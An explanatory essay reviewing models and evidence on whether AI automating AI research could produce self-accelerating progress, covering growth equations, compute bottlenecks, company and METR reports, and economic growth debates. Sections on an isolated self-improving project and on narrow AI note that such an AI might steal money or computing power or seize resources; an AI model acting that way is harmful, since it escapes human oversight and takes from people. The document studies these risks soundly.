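Cunningham and colleagues measure algorithms by their efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700. Four elasticities determine whether such progress can accelerate by itself:

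- $s$ is the percentage change in the rate of discovery when existing efficiency rises by 1%. It is low if the remaining improvements are hard to find.
- $d$ is the percentage change in the rate of discovery when research effort rises by 1%.
- $u$ is the percentage change in research effort when AI capability rises by 1%.
- $c$ is the percentage change in capability when efficiency rises by 1%.

Existing efficiency affects discovery directly, through $s$, and also through more capable AI researchers, through $c$, $u$ and $d$ in turn. The power in the basic growth equation is therefore

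$$p = s + d\,u\,c$$

Progress accelerates by itself if this is greater than one. Subtracting $s$ from both sides and dividing by $1-s$ turns the condition into a product of three terms:

$$\frac{d}{1-s}\times u\times c > 1$$

The fraction is the return to research, the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises after a permanent 1% increase in research effort. For example, the return is one when $d$ is 0.6 and $s$ is 0.4.

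If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, we can estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that efficiency triples every year. Research effort combines human researchers, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI assistants, each weighted by its share of spending. The number of researchers and the computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled every year, so the return is about one.

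For the response of capability to efficiency, they assume that making algorithms three times as efficient helps as much as having three times the computing power. This lets them use the Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. A model trained with twice the computing power scores about 4.5 points higher, so a doubling of efficiency should also be worth about 4.5 points. (In the formula, capability is the exponential of the index, which makes $c$ about 6.5.)

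The remaining term, the response of research effort to capability, is the hardest to measure. Ideally, a company would give a better model to randomly chosen teams and compare their progress with that of its other teams. Without such an experiment, Cunningham and colleagues work out how large the response would have to be.

### Fifteen per cent needed, nine per cent estimated

If the return to research is one and $c$ is 6.5, $u$ must be greater than $1/6.5$, or about 0.15, so each additional point on Epoch's index must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

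Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with what has happened since coding agents appeared. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At 15% per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

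Suppose a company doubles its research effort by hiring. Its efficiency eventually doubles, which raises the capability of its models by 4.5 points. At the threshold, those 4.5 points double research effort again, and the cycle repeats without end. If each point instead raises research effort by 9%, the first round adds 48%, later rounds add 25%, 13% and so on, and the gains eventually run out. The company ends up with almost five times its original efficiency, compared with twice from hiring alone.

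The 9% may well be too high because it relies on engineers' own estimates of their productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues think are very likely overestimates. It also treats a gain for engineers as an equal gain for research as a whole. One estimate puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training a model. If labour has the same weight in research effort, making people four times as productive raises effort by only 59%, or about 3% per point.

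But 9% is an average over many models, and the latest ones may help more per point than the early ones did. If the gain per point rose steadily from zero, an average of 9% would put it at nearly 20% now, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain is rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Another method of estimating the response suggests it is weaker. A company can get more work from AI by running a better model or by running more copies of the same one. Older data suggest that one point of capability is worth about as much as 16% to 35% more copies. Even at 35%, the response reaches 0.15 only if the company spends more than half of its research budget on running AI models. No company publishes that share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low. Their 16% to 35% range combines two studies that used different tasks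 and different generations of models, so I wouldn't put much weight on it.

The return to research is also uncertain, because published estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ enough to reverse the conclusion. The table varies only this estimate and assumes that research effort triples each year. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text.

| Estimated growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
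|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times a year (pretraining, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times a year (pretraining, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times a year (pretraining, used in the calculation) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times a year (all of training) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times a year (all of training) | 2.1 | 7% |

If the last estimate is right, a gain of 9% per point is already enough.

AI companies could narrow this range without revealing how their algorithms work. Cunningham and colleagues would most like to know how fast efficiency is growing inside the companies, how much technical progress comes from AI, and how research spending divides between people, data, experiments and running AI models. The division of spending matters more than it used to. OpenAI said in July 2026 that internal coding assistants' share of its research computing had grown 100-fold in six months. Suppose AI assistants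 make up 5% of a company's research spending and the computing power they use grows 100-fold in a year, while everything else triples. Research effort then grows by a factor of about 3.6 instead of 3. If efficiency only tripled, the return to research would be 0.86 and the threshold would rise to 18%. An easier alternative to publishing accounts would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

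The strength of the loop can also change as it runs. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient makes training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient, and improving it further can never make training more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where it is easy to check whether a change worked, such as in making a program run faster, and least with new model designs. AI could therefore become much better at research on algorithms before it becomes much better at most other work.

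### Models with different assumptions

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, starts from a world where AI already does all AI research. This makes the condition simpler, as Ord explains using Jones's growth equation. Let $L$ be the number of researchers, $\lambda$ the benefit of having more of them work at once, and $\beta$ how quickly ideas get harder to find:

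$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

If all the researchers are AI systems, their number is the available computing power $C$ multiplied by their efficiency $A$. Replacing $L$ with $CA$ gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

The power is greater than one whenever $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. With $\lambda$ at 0.6 and $\beta$ at 0.5, it is 1.1, so progress accelerates on a fixed stock of computers. If ideas get harder to find more quickly, so that $\beta$ is 0.7, the power is 0.9 and progress slows.

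The ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is again the return to research. Once AI does all the research, doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers, so the other two terms in the core loop multiply to one and the return alone determines the outcome. At 9% per point, those two terms currently multiply to only about 0.56. This explains how Eth and Davidson can find a software explosion plausible while Cunningham and colleagues find today's feedback too weak.

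| Work | AI's part in research | Condition for self-sustaining acceleration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Does all of it | Return to research above one | Return between 1 and 4 |
| Davidson and colleagues | Does it as well as people | Combined technological and economic feedback above one | Strong enough in their simulation |
| Ord | Anything from a little to all | Discovery rises more than in proportion to capability | No estimate of current strength |
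| Cunningham and colleagues | Helps human researchers | Product of the three terms above one | Currently below one, but rising |

Like Davidson and colleagues, Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that includes economic feedback, but they leave this feedback out of their calculation for simplicity and because it works more slowly.

Ord points out that models like these describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, since $A$ makes AI researchers cheaper to run but not cleverer. An AI that could also make itself cleverer might improve faster, so he treats the result as something of a lower bound. He also gives an example in which the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of capability, so growth keeps accelerating but capability never reaches infinity. If growth were 10% a year when capability was ten times its starting level, it would be 20% at a hundred times and 30% at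 a thousand times.

The equations above also allow enough weak researchers to substitute for a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) considers this implausible for AI research, because it implies that enough first-year students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore separates capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) from efficiency (the work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power). In this model, AI never takes over every task, but the share left to people can keep shrinking.

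Tadepalli finds that the share of research tasks AI can do and its efficiency at them both have to improve quickly. Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks and every project needs all the tasks in fixed proportions. People can then concentrate on the other half, but research can go at most twice as fast, however fast the AI works. If AI can do more tasks but is no more efficient, a company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more work.

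His estimates suggest that efficiency is the weaker of the two. He estimates that efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year and research staff by a factor of about 2.4. On the logarithmic scale he uses, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives a return of 1.07, just above the threshold of one. The estimates of efficiency growth in his sources range from 9% a year to more than threefold a year.

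He measures an AI model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to better software. In his data, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining work, so better software alone would shrink the share of work that only people can do by more than two thirds a year. This gives a return of 3.45, well above the threshold.

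The capability estimate assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. In real research, a task's length doesn't always match its difficulty. Choosing between two experiments, for example, may take five minutes but require years of experience. The time horizons are also based only on a set of software and research tasks with measured completion times. These tasks probably leave out much of what makes research difficult.

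Tadepalli varied all his inputs within the published ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on which inputs and ranges he chose. He also found that knowing how fast efficiency improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Cunningham and colleagues also count the growth of algorithmic efficiency among their biggest unknowns.

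### What companies and their staff report

Most evidence about how AI affects research comes from the companies that sell AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that each of its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. In April 2026, a model called Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for the 2025 models. But eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much progress, and Anthropic chose both measures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the source of these figures, says AI can't yet develop its own successor without people.

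In September 2026, Anthropic published a more systematic measure. Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright divided the company's model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had taken over each one. By this count, Claude led 26% of the work in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings and, as Tadepalli notes, published only totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings task by task.

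The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If the quarter that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, each project would finish about a quarter sooner, and the company would get only about a third more research done per month. To double the pace, Claude would have to speed up the human-led work as well.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports the company's own finding that its agents could complete some research tasks of four to eight hours, though people had to step in on more than half of the successful ones. The writer Ramez Naam read the results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, the agents were using far more computing power without yet becoming much better at actual research. OpenAI also said it did not know how to reach full self-improvement safely, according to Fortune (2026).

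Experiments show smaller effects than self-reports do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when allowed to use early-2025 AI tools (METR 2026). In a later trial, returning participants took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though both results were consistent with no effect. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger, because programmers who expected to benefit most from AI often stayed out of the trial or didn't submit tasks they didn't want to do without it.

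METR also asked technical workers how much AI had increased the value and speed of their work. Typical answers were 1.4 to 2 times for value and 3 times for speed (METR, 2026). Value can rise less than speed if many of the extra tasks are ones workers wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. A doubling of value over the same 16 points on Epoch's index would be only about 4% per point.

We could instead look at how fast models improve, but faster improvement can have other causes. The best score on Epoch AI's index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, ten months before Anthropic released its coding agent. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People could have invented these without help from AI. Burtsev points out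 more generally that fast progress doesn't prove that AI is amplifying its own improvement, and that amplification can begin too slowly to notice. To detect it, we'd have to measure how much each generation of models helps to build the next, and how much harder the next one is to build.

### An outside review of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to this. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

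Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Including unreleased models raises the estimate, so Anthropic's public models alone would show less acceleration. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If we divide the extra speed in that proportion, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

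This is close to what Anthropic had said. In a document published in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was just under two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. With evidence this uncertain, I don't think it matters much whether the best guess is slightly above or below two.

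Even a clear doubling would not show that the acceleration can sustain itself, because the computing power used for training was still growing, though no faster than before, and so were other inputs. We would also need to know what would happen to the pace if staff and computing power stopped growing.

METR's review contains a hint that the loop is getting stronger. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Cunningham and colleagues calculated a threshold of 15% per point, a rate at which productivity doubles over about five points. The reported gain therefore exceeds the threshold if the internal model scores less than five points above Mythos 5. But these answers came from informal polls and interviews, and the threshold applies to research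 as a whole, including experiments that more productive staff may still have to wait for.

People also disagree about how much such gains speed up overall progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain of roughly 40 times, about ten times the fourfold gain its staff reported. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts that the staff were four times as productive and guesses that a true fivefold speed-up of their work would double the pace. If each doubling of productivity has the same proportional effect on progress, a 12-fold gain would speed it up by 1.6 times on Anthropic's estimate and 2.9 times on Redwood's, with METR's 1.9 in between. If employees exaggerate their gains, as people in METR's earlier trial did, the true relationship is closer to Redwood's guess, and real gains smaller than 12-fold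 are already having a large effect.

The result surprised some people who follow the subject closely. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A year earlier, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, had interviewed 25 researchers and found that academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than those at leading AI companies. The company researchers may have had better information, or working there may have attracted people who already believed in rapid progress. (Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the sample may not be typical of either group.)

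Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that publishing it would show competitors how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. It also saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

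## What a self-improving AI project still needs from outside

An AI company that cut itself off from the outside world would keep its computers, staff and copy of the internet, but it would lose access to new chips, electricity, other people's test results and customers' payments. How much this matters depends on how long the company can operate with what it has, and on whether better software can make up for what it lacks.

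| Input | Can a project stockpile it? | Can better software replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, for a few years | Partly, by doing more with each chip |
| Electricity | Hardly at all | Partly, for the same reason |
| Computing for experiments | Only by owning more chips | Disputed |
| Existing text and other data | Yes | Partly |
| Tests in the real world | No, because nobody knows in advance which ones they will need | Partly, through simulation |
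| Human judgement | Yes, by keeping its staff | Not yet |
| Revenue | Yes, as savings or investors' money | Only by cutting costs |

### Chips and electricity

Chips last for years, but a project that stops buying them will soon have too few to keep up with its competitors. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, or nearly elevenfold in two years. To match competitors who keep buying chips, the project would have to make its software 3.3 times as efficient every year, on top of any efficiency gains its competitors make. If their software efficiency triples each year, the project's would have to rise about tenfold each year.

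Better algorithms may also need more computers before they pay off. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that recent improvements have helped large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme version, with $A$ for the quality of algorithms and $T$ for training compute, capability is

$$C = \min(A, T)\times T$$

If $T$ is 10, improving the algorithms from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but improving them further, even to 1,000, adds nothing until the project gets more computers. However, researchers may have found algorithms suited to large computers mainly because their computers kept growing. A project with a fixed stock of computers would have good reason to look for algorithms that work well on small ones, as university laboratories already do.

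A large data centre needs a continuous supply of electricity, since batteries and generators can run it only briefly. A project could build its own power station, but it would still need fuel or a lot of land, as well as permission to build. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

### Whether AI labour can replace computing

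Improving AI takes both ideas and the computing power to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. What happens if the supply of AI researchers grows very quickly but the computing power for their experiments stays the same?

The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. With $K$ for computing, $L$ for research labour and equal weights on both, research effort is

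$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution. Start with one unit of each input, so that effort is also 1, and then raise labour to 1,000. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, the formula becomes

$$F = \frac{1}{\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{1000}} \approx 2$$

If $\sigma$ is 2, it becomes

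$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{1000}\right)^2 \approx 266$$

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 266 | No limit |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the first tenfold increase in labour raises effort by 82%, and the next hundredfold increase adds only another 10%. After that, the project needs more computers. An elasticity below one always limits how far labour alone can raise effort, but at 0.9 the limit is so high that a project might reach its goal before hitting it.

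Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for whether progress can keep accelerating by itself once AI can do all the thinking. If the elasticity is above one, progress accelerates even without more computers, as long as the benefit of extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If it is below one, extra AI researchers eventually stop helping, and progress could keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could have started the acceleration without AI. They find that fairly implausible.

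One attempt to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing and research labour used the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years, and the companies used far more computing per researcher. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, so labour would replace computing easily.

Another estimate uses the number of experiments instead of the amount of computing power. A company may have to test an idea on a model nearly as large as its best one, and the best models grew so fast that each such test became more expensive even as computing got cheaper. With this measure, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make extra researchers useless without extra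 experiments.

The same behaviour can produce both results. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper, researchers' pay stays the same, and companies use 100 times as much computing per researcher. That response to the lower price suggests an elasticity of 2. But if the largest models have also become 100 times bigger, a full-size test now costs ten times as much, and companies still run as many per researcher as before. The lack of response to the higher price suggests an elasticity of zero.

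Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, so it may partly explain the near-zero result. It also conflicts with the 90% figure for OpenAI, which implies nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training. The higher estimate drops from 2.58 to 0.89 if they calculate the price of computing differently.

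The two results differ mainly over how much a researcher can learn from small experiments. If tests on a model a thousandth of the full size reliably predict full-size results, a company can run a thousand experiments with the computing power needed for one at full size. An AI that kept getting better at making these predictions would let the project run a growing number of useful experiments on the same computers. This seems the most promising way to replace chips with software, though nobody has shown how far it can go.

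### Data, tests and judgement

A project can copy existing text once and keep it, but people disagree about how much new data it would need after that. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that most algorithmic improvements get more out of the same data. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most apparent algorithmic improvements come from better data. Filtering the text a model first learns from seems to help only once, but companies also build practice tasks for later training, and AI systems could help design those.

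Learning about the physical world takes longer. In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy and Besiroglu debated how far AI could speed it up. Clancy pointed out that crops take time to grow, diseases take time to progress, and engineers have to build a rocket before they can see it fail. An AI learning a trade on the job might learn no faster than an apprentice, because the job would provide new examples at the same rate for both.

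Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher, replied that AI could run many tests at once, design them better and replace some with simulations. Suppose a machine has a dial with 1,000 settings, and each test takes a year and reveals whether the best setting is higher or lower. An engineer testing one setting at a time can find the best in about ten years by halving the range with each test. Testing all the settings at once takes only one year but needs 1,000 machines instead of ten. With two such dials that affect each other, testing every combination at once takes a million machines. Parallel tests can save a lot of time when there are few unknowns, but they use a lot of materials, which an isolated project would need to have in stock.

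A project that works only on software can avoid most of this, because it can test its programs on its own computers. It still needs someone to decide what to test. Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to choose which matrix to invert.

In an experiment by METR, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train fastest. People achieve a 1% speed-up for roughly $2,500 of labour. The agents found improvements more cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They seem to have found the easy improvements and then run out of good ideas. The result comes from a single run, and later models may do better.

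An isolated project can keep its human experts, so it doesn't have to get judgement from outside. But if its AI labour grows a thousandfold and the same few people have to direct it, those people limit research in the same way as the fixed stock of computers did.

### Weak links

The same reasoning applies to a whole economy. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, argue that growth may depend on whatever is essential but hard to improve rather than on what we do best. They build on the economist William Baumol's observation that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy. Suppose software accounts for 2% of all spending and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If software became free and unlimited, output would rise by only about 2% until people changed jobs.

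Economists call the slowly improving tasks weak links, since a chain is only as strong as its weakest one. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses them to explain past growth as well. (Charles Jones is an author here too, and the figures come from a preliminary version dated March 2026.) A firm replaces workers with a machine when the machine becomes slightly cheaper, so it gains almost nothing at first. The gains come later, because machines improve faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's.

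They then calculate that about 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but had kept improving the machines they used for tasks they had already automated. If their measurements are right, this strongly supports weak links, but they identified which tasks firms had automated by asking ChatGPT, a step they themselves call "heroic".

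Jones and Tonetti project future growth by assuming that automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, output becomes infinite around 2060, but only when machines take over the last weak links.

The fastest scenario in the same work has growth of 13% a year by 2040, according to the blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the wider disagreement to how seriously people take bottlenecks. Charles Jones himself expects AI to be extremely capable but to add only modestly to growth for some time (Conversable Economist,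 *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, 2026).

### If machines can do nearly everything

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, think growth of 30% a year or more is about as likely as not this century. Their main argument is that AI would let an economy build workers as it builds machines. Today, a country that gets richer can double its machines in a decade or two, but not its people. If AI and robots could do people's work, the country could double both. It would also have twice as many researchers finding new ideas, so output would more than double. Using estimates of how fast ideas get harder to find, they calculate that growth would accelerate if doubling all physical inputs raised output by at least 60%.

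Growth could be explosive for a time even without new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that hardware that matches the human brain's computing power costs about $15,000. If an AI worker needed only that hardware and produced as much as an average American, an economy that invested 20% of its output could grow by 30% a year. If the brain does ten times as much computing as they assume, as some estimates suggest, the economy would have to invest all its output to grow that fast. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, so the required investment would fall over time.

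They also argue that AI could raise output enormously before it can do every task. Suppose people still have to do 10% of tasks, machines do the rest almost instantly, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. Only a tenth of tasks now take much time, and each has ten times as many people working on it, so the economy produces 100 times as much. Over 17 years, that is growth of about 30% a year. If people still had to do a quarter of tasks and the elasticity were a third, output would rise only eightfold.

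In the earlier case, a thousandfold increase in AI labour only doubled research effort with the same elasticity of 0.5. Output rises 100-fold in this example partly because people can move to the tasks machines can't do, whereas AI labour can't be converted into computing power. If nobody changed jobs, output would rise only tenfold. An AI laboratory can make a similar shift only once, by spending its salary budget on computers. If salaries were a third of its costs and computing the rest, it would get 50% more computing.

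In the debate with Besiroglu, Clancy objected that people have been moving out of automated jobs for a century without growth accelerating. In his simple model, machines take over 1% of tasks each year, which gives the remaining tasks about 1% more workers, but inventing also gets 1% harder each year, so growth stays the same. Growth would accelerate only if automation sped up a great deal or reached every task. Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to prevent both, including licences, scarce materials, missing data and customers who prefer people. He put the chance of explosive growth at 10–20% if AI could do most or all human tasks, and Besiroglu put it at 65%.

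Besiroglu thought past automation was a poor guide, because engineers had to design a separate machine for each task, while one AI system might take over many tasks at once. He also proposed that a resource can hold growth back only if the economy needs it, nothing can replace it, and its supply can't grow even tenfold. The world's supply of AI chips doesn't meet the last condition, because it grows 3.3-fold a year, or tenfold in about two years. But chips meet all three conditions for an isolated project that can't make them, because its supply doesn't grow.

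Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar point about natural resources. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and cities cover under 2% of the habitable land, so an economy could grow a great deal before running out of energy or land. A small project doesn't have that room to grow unless it can buy or seize other people's land. Their case for explosive growth relies on factories, power stations and robots increasing together, so it supports rapid growth of a whole economy much more than a takeoff by one isolated project.

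### Money from customers

A company that sells access to its models can spend the revenue on computers and data to build better models. Cunningham and colleagues add the strength of this economic feedback loop to the strength of the core loop. In their model, progress accelerates by itself if the total is above one.

We can roughly estimate how much the economic loop might add. The earlier calculation put the core loop's strength at about 0.56. Suppose each extra point on Epoch's index of AI capability raises a company's revenue by 5%, and the company spends a fixed share of revenue on computing, the price of which stays constant.

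- Training compute: 1% more of it raises the score by 0.065 points and revenue by about 0.33%. That revenue buys 0.33% more training compute, so this loop adds 0.33.
- Research computing: algorithms that are 1% more efficient also raise revenue by 0.33%. If computing makes up two thirds of research effort, spending the revenue on research eventually makes algorithms another 0.22% more efficient, so this loop adds 0.22.

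The total is 1.1. On these assumptions, a company that sells its models can accelerate, whereas one that keeps them secret slows down.

The 5% is a guess, but it isn't unreasonably high. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, and tripling over 16 points of progress would be about 7% per point, but better models probably didn't cause all of that increase. The calculation also assumes that a company's purchases don't drive up the price of chips, which is reasonable for one small buyer but not if the whole industry expands at once.

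Investors can take the place of customers for a while. They already fund most of AI companies' spending because they expect revenue later. But a project that spends $10 billion in its first year and triples its budget annually needs $130 billion over its first three years, and investors would have to provide it without seeing a product. It is therefore easy to stockpile enough money for a six-month takeoff but very hard for a five-year one.

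### Getting better at AI research and little else

An AI could rapidly get better at improving AI without becoming much more useful for other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones need to improve for AI to keep improving AI. They could improve faster than the broad ones because AI helps most with work that is easy to check.

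To see how the two could diverge, suppose AI improves only the fifth of the economy's tasks that resemble AI research, and each doubling of productivity at those tasks takes three quarters as long as the one before. Suppose also that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and that people stay in their jobs.

| Productivity at research-like tasks | Time for the latest doubling | Total output | Growth of output, yearly rate |
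|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.00 | – |
| 2 | 12 months | 1.11 | 11% |
| 4 | 9 months | 1.18 | 8% |
| 8 | 6.8 months | 1.21 | 5% |
| 16 | 5.1 months | 1.23 | 4% |
| 32 | 3.8 months | 1.24 | 2% |

This AI would improve faster and faster on a benchmark of research tasks, but economic growth would fall from 11% a year to 2%. Output could never rise by more than 25% in total, or 56% if people moved to the other tasks.

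The economy would accelerate too if progress on narrow tasks spread to other tasks. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI working only on benchmarks might discover how to learn new jobs from very few examples. There is little sign yet of a large economic effect. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

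A project whose progress stays narrow also has less to sell, so it loses much of the economic feedback that might have kept it accelerating. But a narrow skill could still do great damage. Jones points out that breaking one link is enough to break a chain, and that someone could misuse an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering to hack the financial system. Such an AI might also be able to steal money or computing power that it could not earn.

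## How far one AI developer can pull ahead of the rest

A developer with all the chips, money and staff it needs may still fail to get far ahead, because its rivals can buy the same things and copy its ideas. In a November 2008 post, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson listed the conditions that make competitors' results more or less unequal. His examples were ordinary firms designing the next lawnmower or mobile phone. The more their results vary, the more each firm should worry that this round of competition will be its last.

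### What makes competitors unequal

| Condition | Effect on the gap between competitors |
|---|---|
| Competitors start with unequal resources | Wider |
| Earlier wins help with later ones (cumulative advantage) | Wider |
| A resource costs much less to seize and defend than it is worth | Wider, in favour of whoever seizes it first |
| There are more competitors | The best is closer to the second best, but further above the average |
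| Competitors work longer or spend more before the results are in | Wider |
| Quality depends on a few crucial choices | Wider |
| Competitors need inputs from one another | Narrower |
| Information leaks | Narrower |
| Competitors share standards | Narrower, because leaks are easier to use |
| Laws prevent firms from sharing | Wider |
| Authorities limit how much one firm can win | Narrower |
| Firms own parts of each other or share values | Either: they tolerate larger gaps but share more information |
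| Each competitor can adapt to a different niche | More of them survive |
| Customers care a lot about small differences in quality | Wider |
| Users want whatever other users have | The most popular product can win without being the best |

Firms tend to end up further apart when quality depends on a few crucial choices than when it depends on many small ones. Suppose a product's quality runs from 0 to 100 and a firm is equally likely to get each design choice right or wrong. If one choice is worth all 100 points, two firms end up 100 points apart half the time. If there are 100 choices worth one point each, they end up within 10 points of each other about 86% of the time.

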